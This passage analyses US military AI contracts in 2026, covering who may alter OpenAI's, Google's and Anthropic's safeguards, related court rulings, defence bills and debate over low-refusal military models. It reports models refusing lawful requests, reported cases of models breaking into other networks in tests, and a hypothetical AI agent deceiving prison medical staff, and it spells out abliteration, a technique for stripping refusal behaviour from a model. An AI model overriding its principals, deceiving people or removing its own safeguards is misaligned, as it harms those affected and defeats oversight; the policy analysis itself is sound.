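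Trump directed agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the policy will also lead to specific contract requirements.

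Repeatedly suspending military accounts would probably amount to a pattern of conduct by the company, but a model's occasional refusals would hardly qualify. The Pentagon took separate action against Anthropic. Breaking Defense reported in July that contractors had until 29 September to remove all Anthropic products. However, a federal judge overturned the company's supply-chain designation about a month before that deadline.

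Trump barred agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The ban adds little protection because it covers only surveillance that other rules already forbid. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties.

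If the law allowed an agency to buy location data about Americans, as in the earlier example of phone locations, nothing in the memorandum would clearly stop an analyst from asking a model to track them. OpenAI's contract language of March 2026 prohibits deliberate tracking of that kind. A company's restriction can therefore protect people where the government's own rules don't. The memorandum makes such a restriction harder to enforce because it directs agencies to remove the company's power to cut off the system. OpenAI could still complain, go to court or decline to renew the contract.

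Trump ordered a classified annex to the policy within 90 days, and it could contain instructions about refusals. He also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. A standard test of refusals would fit among these methods, but the memorandum doesn't mention one.

The table compares the public documents with the disputed definition in P00003.

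| Document | Permission for every lawful use | Refusals caused by the vendor's policies | Training the model differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth memo, January 2026 | Required in AI contracts | No specific order | Only to avoid ideological "tuning" |
| P00003, disputed text | Not part of the definition | Minimal, as with all refusals | Probably necessary |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Required | Banned | Not required for refusals |
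| GSA revision, June 2026 | Dropped | Ban dropped | Only to avoid ideological bias |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Not mentioned | Limits on a vendor's power to block or change a system | Systems must be "steerable" |

The definition in P00003 is unusual because it specifies a result. It made no exception for refusals that come from training, so OpenAI could not have defended a refusal by pointing out that only retraining would remove it. A vendor could have used that defence under GSA's draft, where the cause of a refusal mattered.

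### The weapons directive and Congress

If a contract permits every lawful use, the main limits on the military come from the law and any Pentagon policy the contract refers to. The most important policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that even the term "autonomous weapons" is in dispute.

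If an AI company relies on this directive as a safeguard, its customer, the Pentagon, can rewrite that safeguard without a vote in Congress. Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and required a review every year. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

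The directive also has limited relevance to chatbots because it is about weapon systems, whereas a language model that ranks targets only advises an officer, who decides whether to attack. The House of Representatives' defence bill for 2027 would address this gap. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee proposed in May that the Pentagon update its policies for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force. The updated policies would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement and auditing. The airstrike request would probably fall under such rules, so the Pentagon would have to test a model for that use even if the model answered every question.

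The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version of the defense bill on 10 June. It would require that operators be able to supervise, stop and manually control a covered system, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The bill would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

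The committee wanted to write the directive's existing review process into law, which would prevent a defence secretary from abolishing it by memo. It assigned the checking of systems under realistic conditions to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The Arms Control Association says the protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

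Laws of this kind would narrow what a contract for "any lawful use" permits, even if OpenAI did nothing, but they would not directly change how often a model refuses. Neither the House committee's summary nor the Arms Control Association's account mentions refusal rates or vendors' usage policies.

A provision about intellectual property might matter more for a Mission Model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects that both bills would presume the government has broad rights to everything a contractor delivers, unless the contractor proves otherwise. If this presumption covered a customised model, the Pentagon might be able to ask another company to retrain it. OpenAI could perhaps avoid this by selling access to the model without handing over its weights.

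By mid-October, the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's version had only passed committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add stronger limits. In early December, Congress was still considering what to include.

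Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold report that the previous year's defence act, which is already law, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The act also sets up a committee of senior officials to make policy on the risks of advanced AI. The Pentagon could use the framework to measure both unnecessary refusals and harmful compliance before it signs another agreement like the one with OpenAI.

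## What the companies' contracts say about changing safeguards

Public rules don't settle who may change a model that refuses a lawful military request, so that depends on each company's contract. OpenAI says it alone decides which safeguards run with its models on the classified networks. Google has reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Most of the other companies with classified agreements are known to have accepted any lawful use, but what they agreed about safeguards is secret. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and in September 2026 an appeals court let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of military systems.

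### OpenAI's agreement for the classified networks

OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February 2026 and published extracts the next day. The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring of citizens.

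OpenAI also says it will protect those lines by running its models only in cloud data centres, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. It operates the safety stack and can update the classifiers in it. It won't supply models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop", though OpenAI doesn't explain what they can see or stop.

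The promise about guardrails would still allow a model that refuses much less than ChatGPT. OpenAI's most permissive cybersecurity model seldom refuses, but the company vets the customers and monitors their use, so it probably wouldn't say that the model's guardrails are off. A Mission Model could be just as permissive about targeting without breaking the promise.

OpenAI says the deal gives it "full discretion" over the safety stack, which is the most important term for refusals. The contract clauses it has quoted cover what the Pentagon may do with the system, and none mentions who controls the safeguards. The right may be in the "System Oversight" section of the February contract document, but the government redacted that section in full, so for now outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the Pentagon cannot order a change.

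It is also unclear how this discretion fits with permission for all lawful purposes. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought so hard over similar wording because people believed such a clause would make it illegal to build a safety stack that deliberately refuses lawful and otherwise safe requests. He relies partly on private sources and doesn't vouch for the legal theory. If the theory is correct, OpenAI can decide how its safeguards work but can't use them to block lawful advice on targets.

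OpenAI could reasonably answer that permission to use a product for any lawful purpose doesn't normally oblige the maker to ensure that the product can do everything lawful. For example, a company that may drive a leased van on any lawful trip can't demand that the manufacturer remove the speed limiter. The clause's reference to safety protocols would also help OpenAI, although the Pentagon could cite its reference to operational requirements. Mowshowitz concludes that the deal rests mainly on trust. OpenAI seems to believe that the Pentagon will accept the safety stack's refusals, but he reports that others are deeply sceptical.

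### Whether the red lines go beyond existing law

Critics argue that the February wording mostly repeated rules the Pentagon already had to follow. The weapons clause bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could narrow the ban by changing that policy.

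The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with a list of existing laws and directives. But the government maintains that it may buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data in this way. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, had told a user on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse commercial data at scale.

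OpenAI and the Pentagon dealt with part of this problem on 2 March by adding language that bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through purchased data. OpenAI says the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the service without a new agreement.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new language improved on current law if both sides acted in good faith. But in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he described how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer could get round it. The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which gives "surveillance" a technical meaning that may not cover searches of data the government has bought. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single search for everyone who had a certain phone near a certain street on one day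 would arguably be neither. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but readers can check his argument against the published wording.

The analyst with a data broker's spreadsheet of phone locations could try the same defence, because grouping the phones once by where they are overnight is a single search. The defence is strained because the clause expressly mentions purchased data, but OpenAI can't count on the Pentagon's lawyers to reject it.

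OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract. According to almost all the legal opinions Mowshowitz had seen, this is mistaken. He thought OpenAI's argument was stronger for the weapons clause, which cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023. But that date appears in a sentence about testing weapon systems, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Trump has since ordered an update of the directive, so OpenAI may have to defend its interpretation.

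OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify its position only by releasing the contract. Mulligan had written that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language".

OpenAI's better argument is that its red lines don't depend on the contract's wording alone. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI employee giving his own opinion, makes this case in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He thinks the safeguards and monitoring are a better test of the deal than the contract language. He argues that safeguards that miss some requests could still prevent mass surveillance because of the scale involved. He is more uneasy about models that help people select targets, and wants very extensive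 testing before OpenAI's models do so at scale.

If Barak is right, refusals matter a great deal to the agreement, because a model that almost never refused would leave only the classifiers and OpenAI's staff to cover the gaps in the contract. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to reject an open-ended promise of minimal refusal rates, which somewhat supports its claim that it did.

On 3 March Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. This is compatible with OpenAI's discretion over the safety stack, because Hegseth would decide what officers may ask for and OpenAI would decide how the model responds.

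### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

OpenAI published principles for national security work on 8 July 2026. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to the company's existing Pentagon work and describes the contract's restrictions as consistent with them.

OpenAI writes in the principles that offensive military operations and uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed". Systems that automate substantial parts of targeting, or that bear directly on decisions to use force, need "heightened scrutiny". A review should consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively.

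OpenAI could therefore build a model that ranks drone strike targets for an officer without breaking its own principles, provided it decided that the officer was still exercising real judgement. Its rules for consumer ChatGPT probably forbid the same answer. OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it, which would be an obvious danger if an officer received a new ranking every few minutes.

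The principles also allow more autonomy than OpenAI's February summary, which ruled out directing autonomous weapons. The company now writes that appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions about conditions such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. A commander might authorise drones to attack missile launchers in one valley for two hours, and let the software choose individual launchers. The February summary seems to exclude this. The contract clause is closer to the principles than the summary is, because it never banned every autonomous weapon.

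OpenAI has also softened its position on its own role in oversight. In February it said its cloud deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. In July it wrote that its visibility may "appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings and that government officials, not OpenAI, should oversee how agencies use AI. It can still narrow, suspend or end a partnership, but it would first have to learn of a problem.

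### Google's agreement

In late April 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. 9to5Google quotes a term requiring the company to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" when the government asks. Another term, quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

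The sourcing for these terms is thin. The Information relied on a single anonymous source, according to an article from The Verge that Slashdot reposted. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* confirmed the "all lawful use" language through its own source, but credits The Information for the term on safety settings. Google's public statement defends its national security work without confirming or denying that term, and the coverage includes no denial from the company. The quoted language makes The Information's report more credible than a paraphrase would.

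Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reads the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He saw no such duty in the public parts of OpenAI's contract, but warned that other parts might undermine OpenAI's assurances.

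The quoted words could mean less than Bullock thinks. A duty to "assist in adjusting" isn't clearly a duty to remove, and "settings and filters" most naturally means things Google can change without training a new model. If Gemini's refusals come mainly from training, as the refusals in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests did, switching off every filter could still leave most of them in place.

Google may have been willing to go further. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, campaigned inside the company against the deal. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a message he sent to colleagues in February, in which he cited reporting that Google had already "removed some model-level restrictions" for unclassified Pentagon work. The message doesn't specify which ones, but "model-level" suggests the restrictions involved more than a filter.

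Google's limits on use also look weaker than OpenAI's. According to Nolan, the agreement says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Experts consider this a statement of intent that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow. Turner had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight mechanisms. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner writes that senior policy staff never gave him an answer. He left the company on 9 June.

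### xAI and the companies announced in May

Nolan reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar language on lawful use. It is not publicly known whether any of them must change its safeguards on request or kept the discretion that OpenAI claims. The released prototype papers for xAI and Google have no section on system oversight. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI negotiated something they lack, because such a section would more likely appear in their agreements covering the classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September.

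The Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements on 1 May. *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists eight companies, one more than the first news reports, and includes Oracle. Another is Reflection AI, which had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July. Some of the eight mainly supply chips or data centres. Such a company may control a filter around someone else's model but not the model's training, so a clause about safety settings would mean something different in its contract than in a model developer's.

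On 7 July, Warren asked seven of the companies to release their full contracts. She also gave the Pentagon until 20 July to state which products it uses in classified systems, in what situations, and whether the agreements allow domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. No company appeared to have published its full contract by early December. Her questions to the Pentagon were about how the military uses the technology, so even complete answers would not have shown who may change a model's refusals.

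### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had the first of these models on the classified networks. Mowshowitz says its Claude Gov came with trained refusals, classifiers and Anthropic engineers who could monitor requests. He adds that nobody had claimed the model refused a request it should have accepted. The Verge had reported that the model had "looser guardrails", which is compatible with his account because a model can refuse less than the public version and still have safeguards.

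Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the contract would permit. Anthropic wanted to keep two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the later appeals court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company agree within three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology and Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March.

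The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might interfere with its own product. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, pointed to Anthropic's rejection of the contract term and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'"

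Hegseth had acted under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March, as CBS News reported, and struck it down on 27 August. The trade publication MeriTalk lists her grounds as unlawful retaliation for protected speech, denial of due process and violations of administrative law. She left the Pentagon free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis to expect sabotage.

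The other designation relied on a broader procurement law from 2018, and the appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld it on 25 September, two to one. The majority read "supply chain risk" to include the risk that anyone, even someone with good intentions, might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In response to the point about a kill switch, it said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

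Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" in this law meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and that the law did not cover a contractor who enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

That warning applies most obviously to OpenAI. A company with "full discretion" over its safety stack can alter its guardrails, and OpenAI trains its own models, so it has the same technical abilities that worried Michael. On the majority's reading, a company might accept every lawful use in its contract and still create a supply-chain risk by training its next model to refuse targeting requests. OpenAI is safer in one respect. The majority gave considerable weight to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses, and OpenAI has no such open dispute. *D.C.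 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens the conduct that can count as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. OpenAI had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the August victory is of limited use to Anthropic, because the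 2018 law lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

### When a model refuses a lawful request

The table compares the agreements. "Contract text" marks wording a company has published from its contract, "company statement" marks a company's own description, and "reporting" marks terms known only from journalists or other outside sources.

| Company | Uses permitted | Who may change the safeguards | Limits on use |
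|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes (contract text) | OpenAI, at its "full discretion" (company statement) | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of weapons where the rules require human control; no high-stakes decisions that require human approval (contract text) |
| Google | Any lawful purpose (reporting) | Google must help adjust settings and filters on request (reporting) | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without human oversight (reporting) |
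| xAI | All lawful use (reporting) | Not public | Not public |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Similar to xAI (reporting) | Not public | Not public |
| Reflection AI, Oracle | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic, 2025 contract | No clause for all lawful uses (reporting) | Anthropic ran its own safety stack, perhaps without a contractual right to (reporting) | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans (court opinion) |

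Suppose an officer on a classified network gives a model a list of 12 enemy ammunition depots and asks in what order to strike them. The model refuses, even though military lawyers have approved all 12 as lawful targets and a commander will make the final decision.

With an OpenAI model, the officer could reword the request or ask the staff who run the platform to add an instruction explaining who the users are. If neither worked, the officer would probably go to one of OpenAI's embedded engineers, who would need to find out whether a classifier or the model itself had caused the refusal. OpenAI could adjust a classifier fairly quickly. If the model itself was the cause, OpenAI would have to supply a different version of it, which could take weeks.

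According to OpenAI, the company decides whether to change its safeguards. It might well agree to the Pentagon's request, since its principles permit help with targeting after closer scrutiny. If it declined, the Pentagon could argue that a right to use the system for all lawful purposes means little if the system refuses the work. The Pentagon could also switch to another company's model or let the contract lapse. The Anthropic ruling gives the Pentagon a harsher option, and OpenAI's managers would know this when considering the officer's request.

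With a Google model, the officer's superiors could ask the company to adjust the safety settings. Google would have to help even if it disapproved of the strikes, because it has no veto over lawful operations. If a filter had caused the refusal, adjusting the settings should solve the problem. If the refusal came from training, Google could argue that it had already adjusted every setting, and the Pentagon could argue that training is a safety setting too. The reported terms don't settle that dispute.

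A looser filter would also affect requests other than the officer's. If a colleague later submitted a list that included a working hospital, the filter might let both requests through because it has no access to the lawyers' approval. The model would then have to rely on its own training to tell them apart. Google lacks a veto only over lawful decisions, but the government would normally be the first to judge whether a strike was lawful. Mowshowitz reads Altman's statements as leaving that judgement to the Pentagon in OpenAI's case too.

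Few people would learn that a safeguard had changed. At OpenAI, the embedded engineer and probably some of the cleared safety researchers would know. In its principles, OpenAI suggests audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them, but doesn't promise them for every deployment. At Google, whoever adjusted the filter would know that the Pentagon had asked, though perhaps not why. Turner argues that Google can't weigh the deal's benefits and harms because it can't know which lawful purposes Gemini serves. A request to loosen a filter might be one of the company's few hints about those purposes. Google's other employees might hear nothing, since the company never announced the deal internally and Turner learned of it from a group chat.

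Congress might not find out either, because none of the published or reported terms requires OpenAI, Google or the Pentagon to tell it that a model has begun to refuse less. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced an initiative in August 2026 to give oversight bodies training, tools and expertise, but those would help an inspector who already had the records of a changed safeguard.

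## The arguments over a military model that seldom refuses

The best argument for the Pentagon's request is the case of the officer whose model won't help with 12 lawful targets. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI argue more generally that soldiers need accurate information in "time-critical and dangerous situations", and that much of this information concerns violence. Soldiers also need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. For example, a soldier who is about to drive down a road may ask where insurgents usually hide roadside bombs. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question.

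Pentagon officials add that a company's restrictions could impede a mission. They see safety conditions like Anthropic's as unrealistic and say military operations take place in grey zones, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, worries that troops will come to depend on a single untrustworthy tool. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes him as fearing that a rogue developer could poison a model "to make it not do what you want at the time". He was talking about sabotage, but an honest refusal would have the same effect on an officer who had no other way to do the work.

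There is little public evidence that refusals have cost lives. EdgeRunner's tests show that models refuse many questions soldiers might ask, but they didn't measure what happened afterwards. Mowshowitz reported that nobody had claimed Anthropic's military model wrongly refused a request. An officer can usually turn to a manual, a colleague or another company's model instead. That will become harder if staff stop practising the work, so the argument for a model that seldom refuses may be stronger in a few years. Some military leaders also don't want to move fast on battlefield AI, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

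Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". The idea of separate guardrails for national security worries her. The Intercept argues that a model would need much looser safeguards before any military could use it for spying, targeting and killing. EdgeRunner's researchers would agree, but they differ from Khlaaf on whether a developer can loosen some safeguards and keep the rest.

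FitzGerald and colleagues want a "tailored approach" that removes only the behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. They would keep many other safety behaviours, and their examples of what developers guard against include harassment, deceptive content, unlawful impersonation and the exposure of personal information. But which behaviours get in the way depends on the mission. Deceiving an enemy is an ordinary part of war, and intelligence officers routinely handle personal information, so a commander could describe several of these safeguards as obstacles.

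Their own experiment supports Khlaaf more than it supports them. They reduced refusals with a method called abliteration, which records the model's activations on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, neither of them military. Subtracting the harmless average ν from the harmful average μ gives a vector r = μ − ν, roughly the direction in which the activations move when a prompt looks harmful. At full strength, the method then replaces each matrix W that writes to the model's running internal state with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Those matrices can no longer push the activations in that direction, so the model is less likely to refuse.

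The researchers applied the method at many strengths. The most lightly altered version answered 3% of the veterans' military questions and refused 95% of the non-military prompts used to tune the method. A version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions refused only 57% of those prompts, and one that answered 93% refused only 10%. The change that made the model more useful to soldiers also made it much more likely to help with harmful non-military requests.

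Abliteration is a blunt method, and FitzGerald and colleagues call it a stopgap. A developer that retrains a model can reward it for answering one kind of request and refusing another, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that this can reduce mistaken refusals without losing warranted ones.

This works when the wording of a request reveals the difference. A model can learn to help target an ammunition depot and to refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but it can't learn to tell apart two lists of coordinates that are both labelled "depot" when one of the buildings is a clinic. For requests like these, the developer has to decide whether it would rather the model wrongly refuse or wrongly help. A developer that signs a contract for minimal refusals makes that choice in advance, and Khlaaf's objection is strongest here.

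### Who should decide

The Pentagon's other main argument is that private companies should not try to control how the military operates. It said this during its dispute with Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Pentagon's technology chief called Anthropic's limits "not democratic", according to a Breaking Defense headline reproduced in the blog post *Pentagon-Anthropic Clash Reaches Inflection Point* (2026). Voters choose the president and Congress, and Congress writes the laws on the use of force. If a company's filter blocks a lawful strike, unelected people have made a decision about war.

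Khlaaf accepts much of this. She told The Intercept that it is worrying for private corporations to have power over decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". Her concern covers both the targets a company's model recommends and the guardrails that limit what a military can do with the model. OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack would therefore not reassure her, even if the company used that discretion to make the model refuse more.

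She also objects to the contracts' "risk forecasting" exercises. She thinks the companies' forecasts so far have had little evidence and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products, and that the public needs independent assessments. She also doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic are fit to help design guardrails, because both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

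Khlaaf and Hegseth both object to companies deciding how armed forces may fight. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to decide, within the law, while Khlaaf wants someone independent to examine the risks. A model with few refusals would not provide that independent examination.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the companies are independent enough to restrain the Pentagon. She told The Intercept that the contracts have engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were proclaiming firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". That term also covers software that patrols a network or steers an unarmed vehicle, which weakens the contradiction. Her broader point about independence is harder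 to answer, because the embedded engineer who would have to object to a change in the safeguards works with the customer every day.

A supplier can reply to the Pentagon that a government's authority over war doesn't oblige any particular firm to build what the government wants. A shipyard may decline to make minelayers, and the navy can order them elsewhere. Anthropic made its case partly in these terms. According to the New York Times guide, it argued that contracts should limit the technology to uses that match what the technology can "reliably and responsibly do". A manufacturer is well placed to make that judgement about its own product.

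According to Salon (2026), Hegseth threatened either to take his business elsewhere or to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to produce the model he wanted. The Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Someone can think voters should control the use of force without accepting the second option, because it concerns what a company must make.

The supplier's reply is most convincing when the company states its limits openly before the sale, because the Pentagon then knows what it is buying and can choose a rival. It is less convincing when a company keeps its rules secret or tightens a classifier after officers have come to depend on the model. It would also weaken if only one or two firms could supply such models, since the government would then be bound by their private choices. That hasn't happened, as eight companies have signed up for the classified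 networks, although not all of them develop models.

The appeal to elected government also depends on somebody enforcing the law. Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* reports that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to allow any use that the Pentagon itself deemed lawful. Opinio Juris objects that the meaning of "any lawful use" depends on how this administration understands its obligations, especially under the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further, treating the rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That inference is weak, because a government can reject a vendor's rules and still follow strict rules of its own, and the Pentagon's treatment of its own checks is better evidence.

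### Refusal and unlawful orders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for wanting limits. In an interview quoted by Salon, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he was worried about swarms of autonomous drones, because constitutional protections depend on there being "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". By this argument, machines that take over the work of those humans should also be able to refuse illegal orders.

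A soldier's duty to disobey unlawful orders is less clear than this suggests. According to a Lawfare article, US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, and no criminal penalty enforces a duty to disobey one. The main pressure on soldiers to disobey is that they can't defend a crime by citing orders that any ordinary person would have known were unlawful. Dan Maurer, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, told CNN that military leaders who are confident an order is unlawful should disobey it and then report it through the chain of command. AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond* summarises the interview and distinguishes such orders from policies that a soldier merely dislikes.

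Reminding troops about illegal orders has become risky. Senator Mark Kelly, whose amendment on lethal force is in the Senate's defence bill, appeared in a video on the subject. According to Defense One, Hegseth threatened to court-martial him and later moved to reduce his military rank and pension. Kelly sued.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) discuss AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They propose that agents in high-stakes government work should be built to be loyal to the people they serve, but to refuse to break the law for them. The alternative is what they call an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. The usual deterrents for human officials, which are prison, lawsuits and disgrace, don't work on a henchman because it risks nothing.

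They illustrate this with a prison. A warden who is angry with a prisoner fakes a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, the state may be immune, and the agent deceived the medical staff.

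The larger danger is a leader who wants to seize power. Such a leader needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) uses a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. A team of AI agents trained only for loyalty might carry out that order when no human soldier would.

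A law-following model would fit a contract that allows any lawful use. It would put the 12 ammunition depots in order and refuse only what the law forbids, so the Pentagon would in theory lose nothing if it wanted only lawful work. The model might not satisfy a demand for minimal refusals, though, because it would refuse often if people often made unlawful requests.

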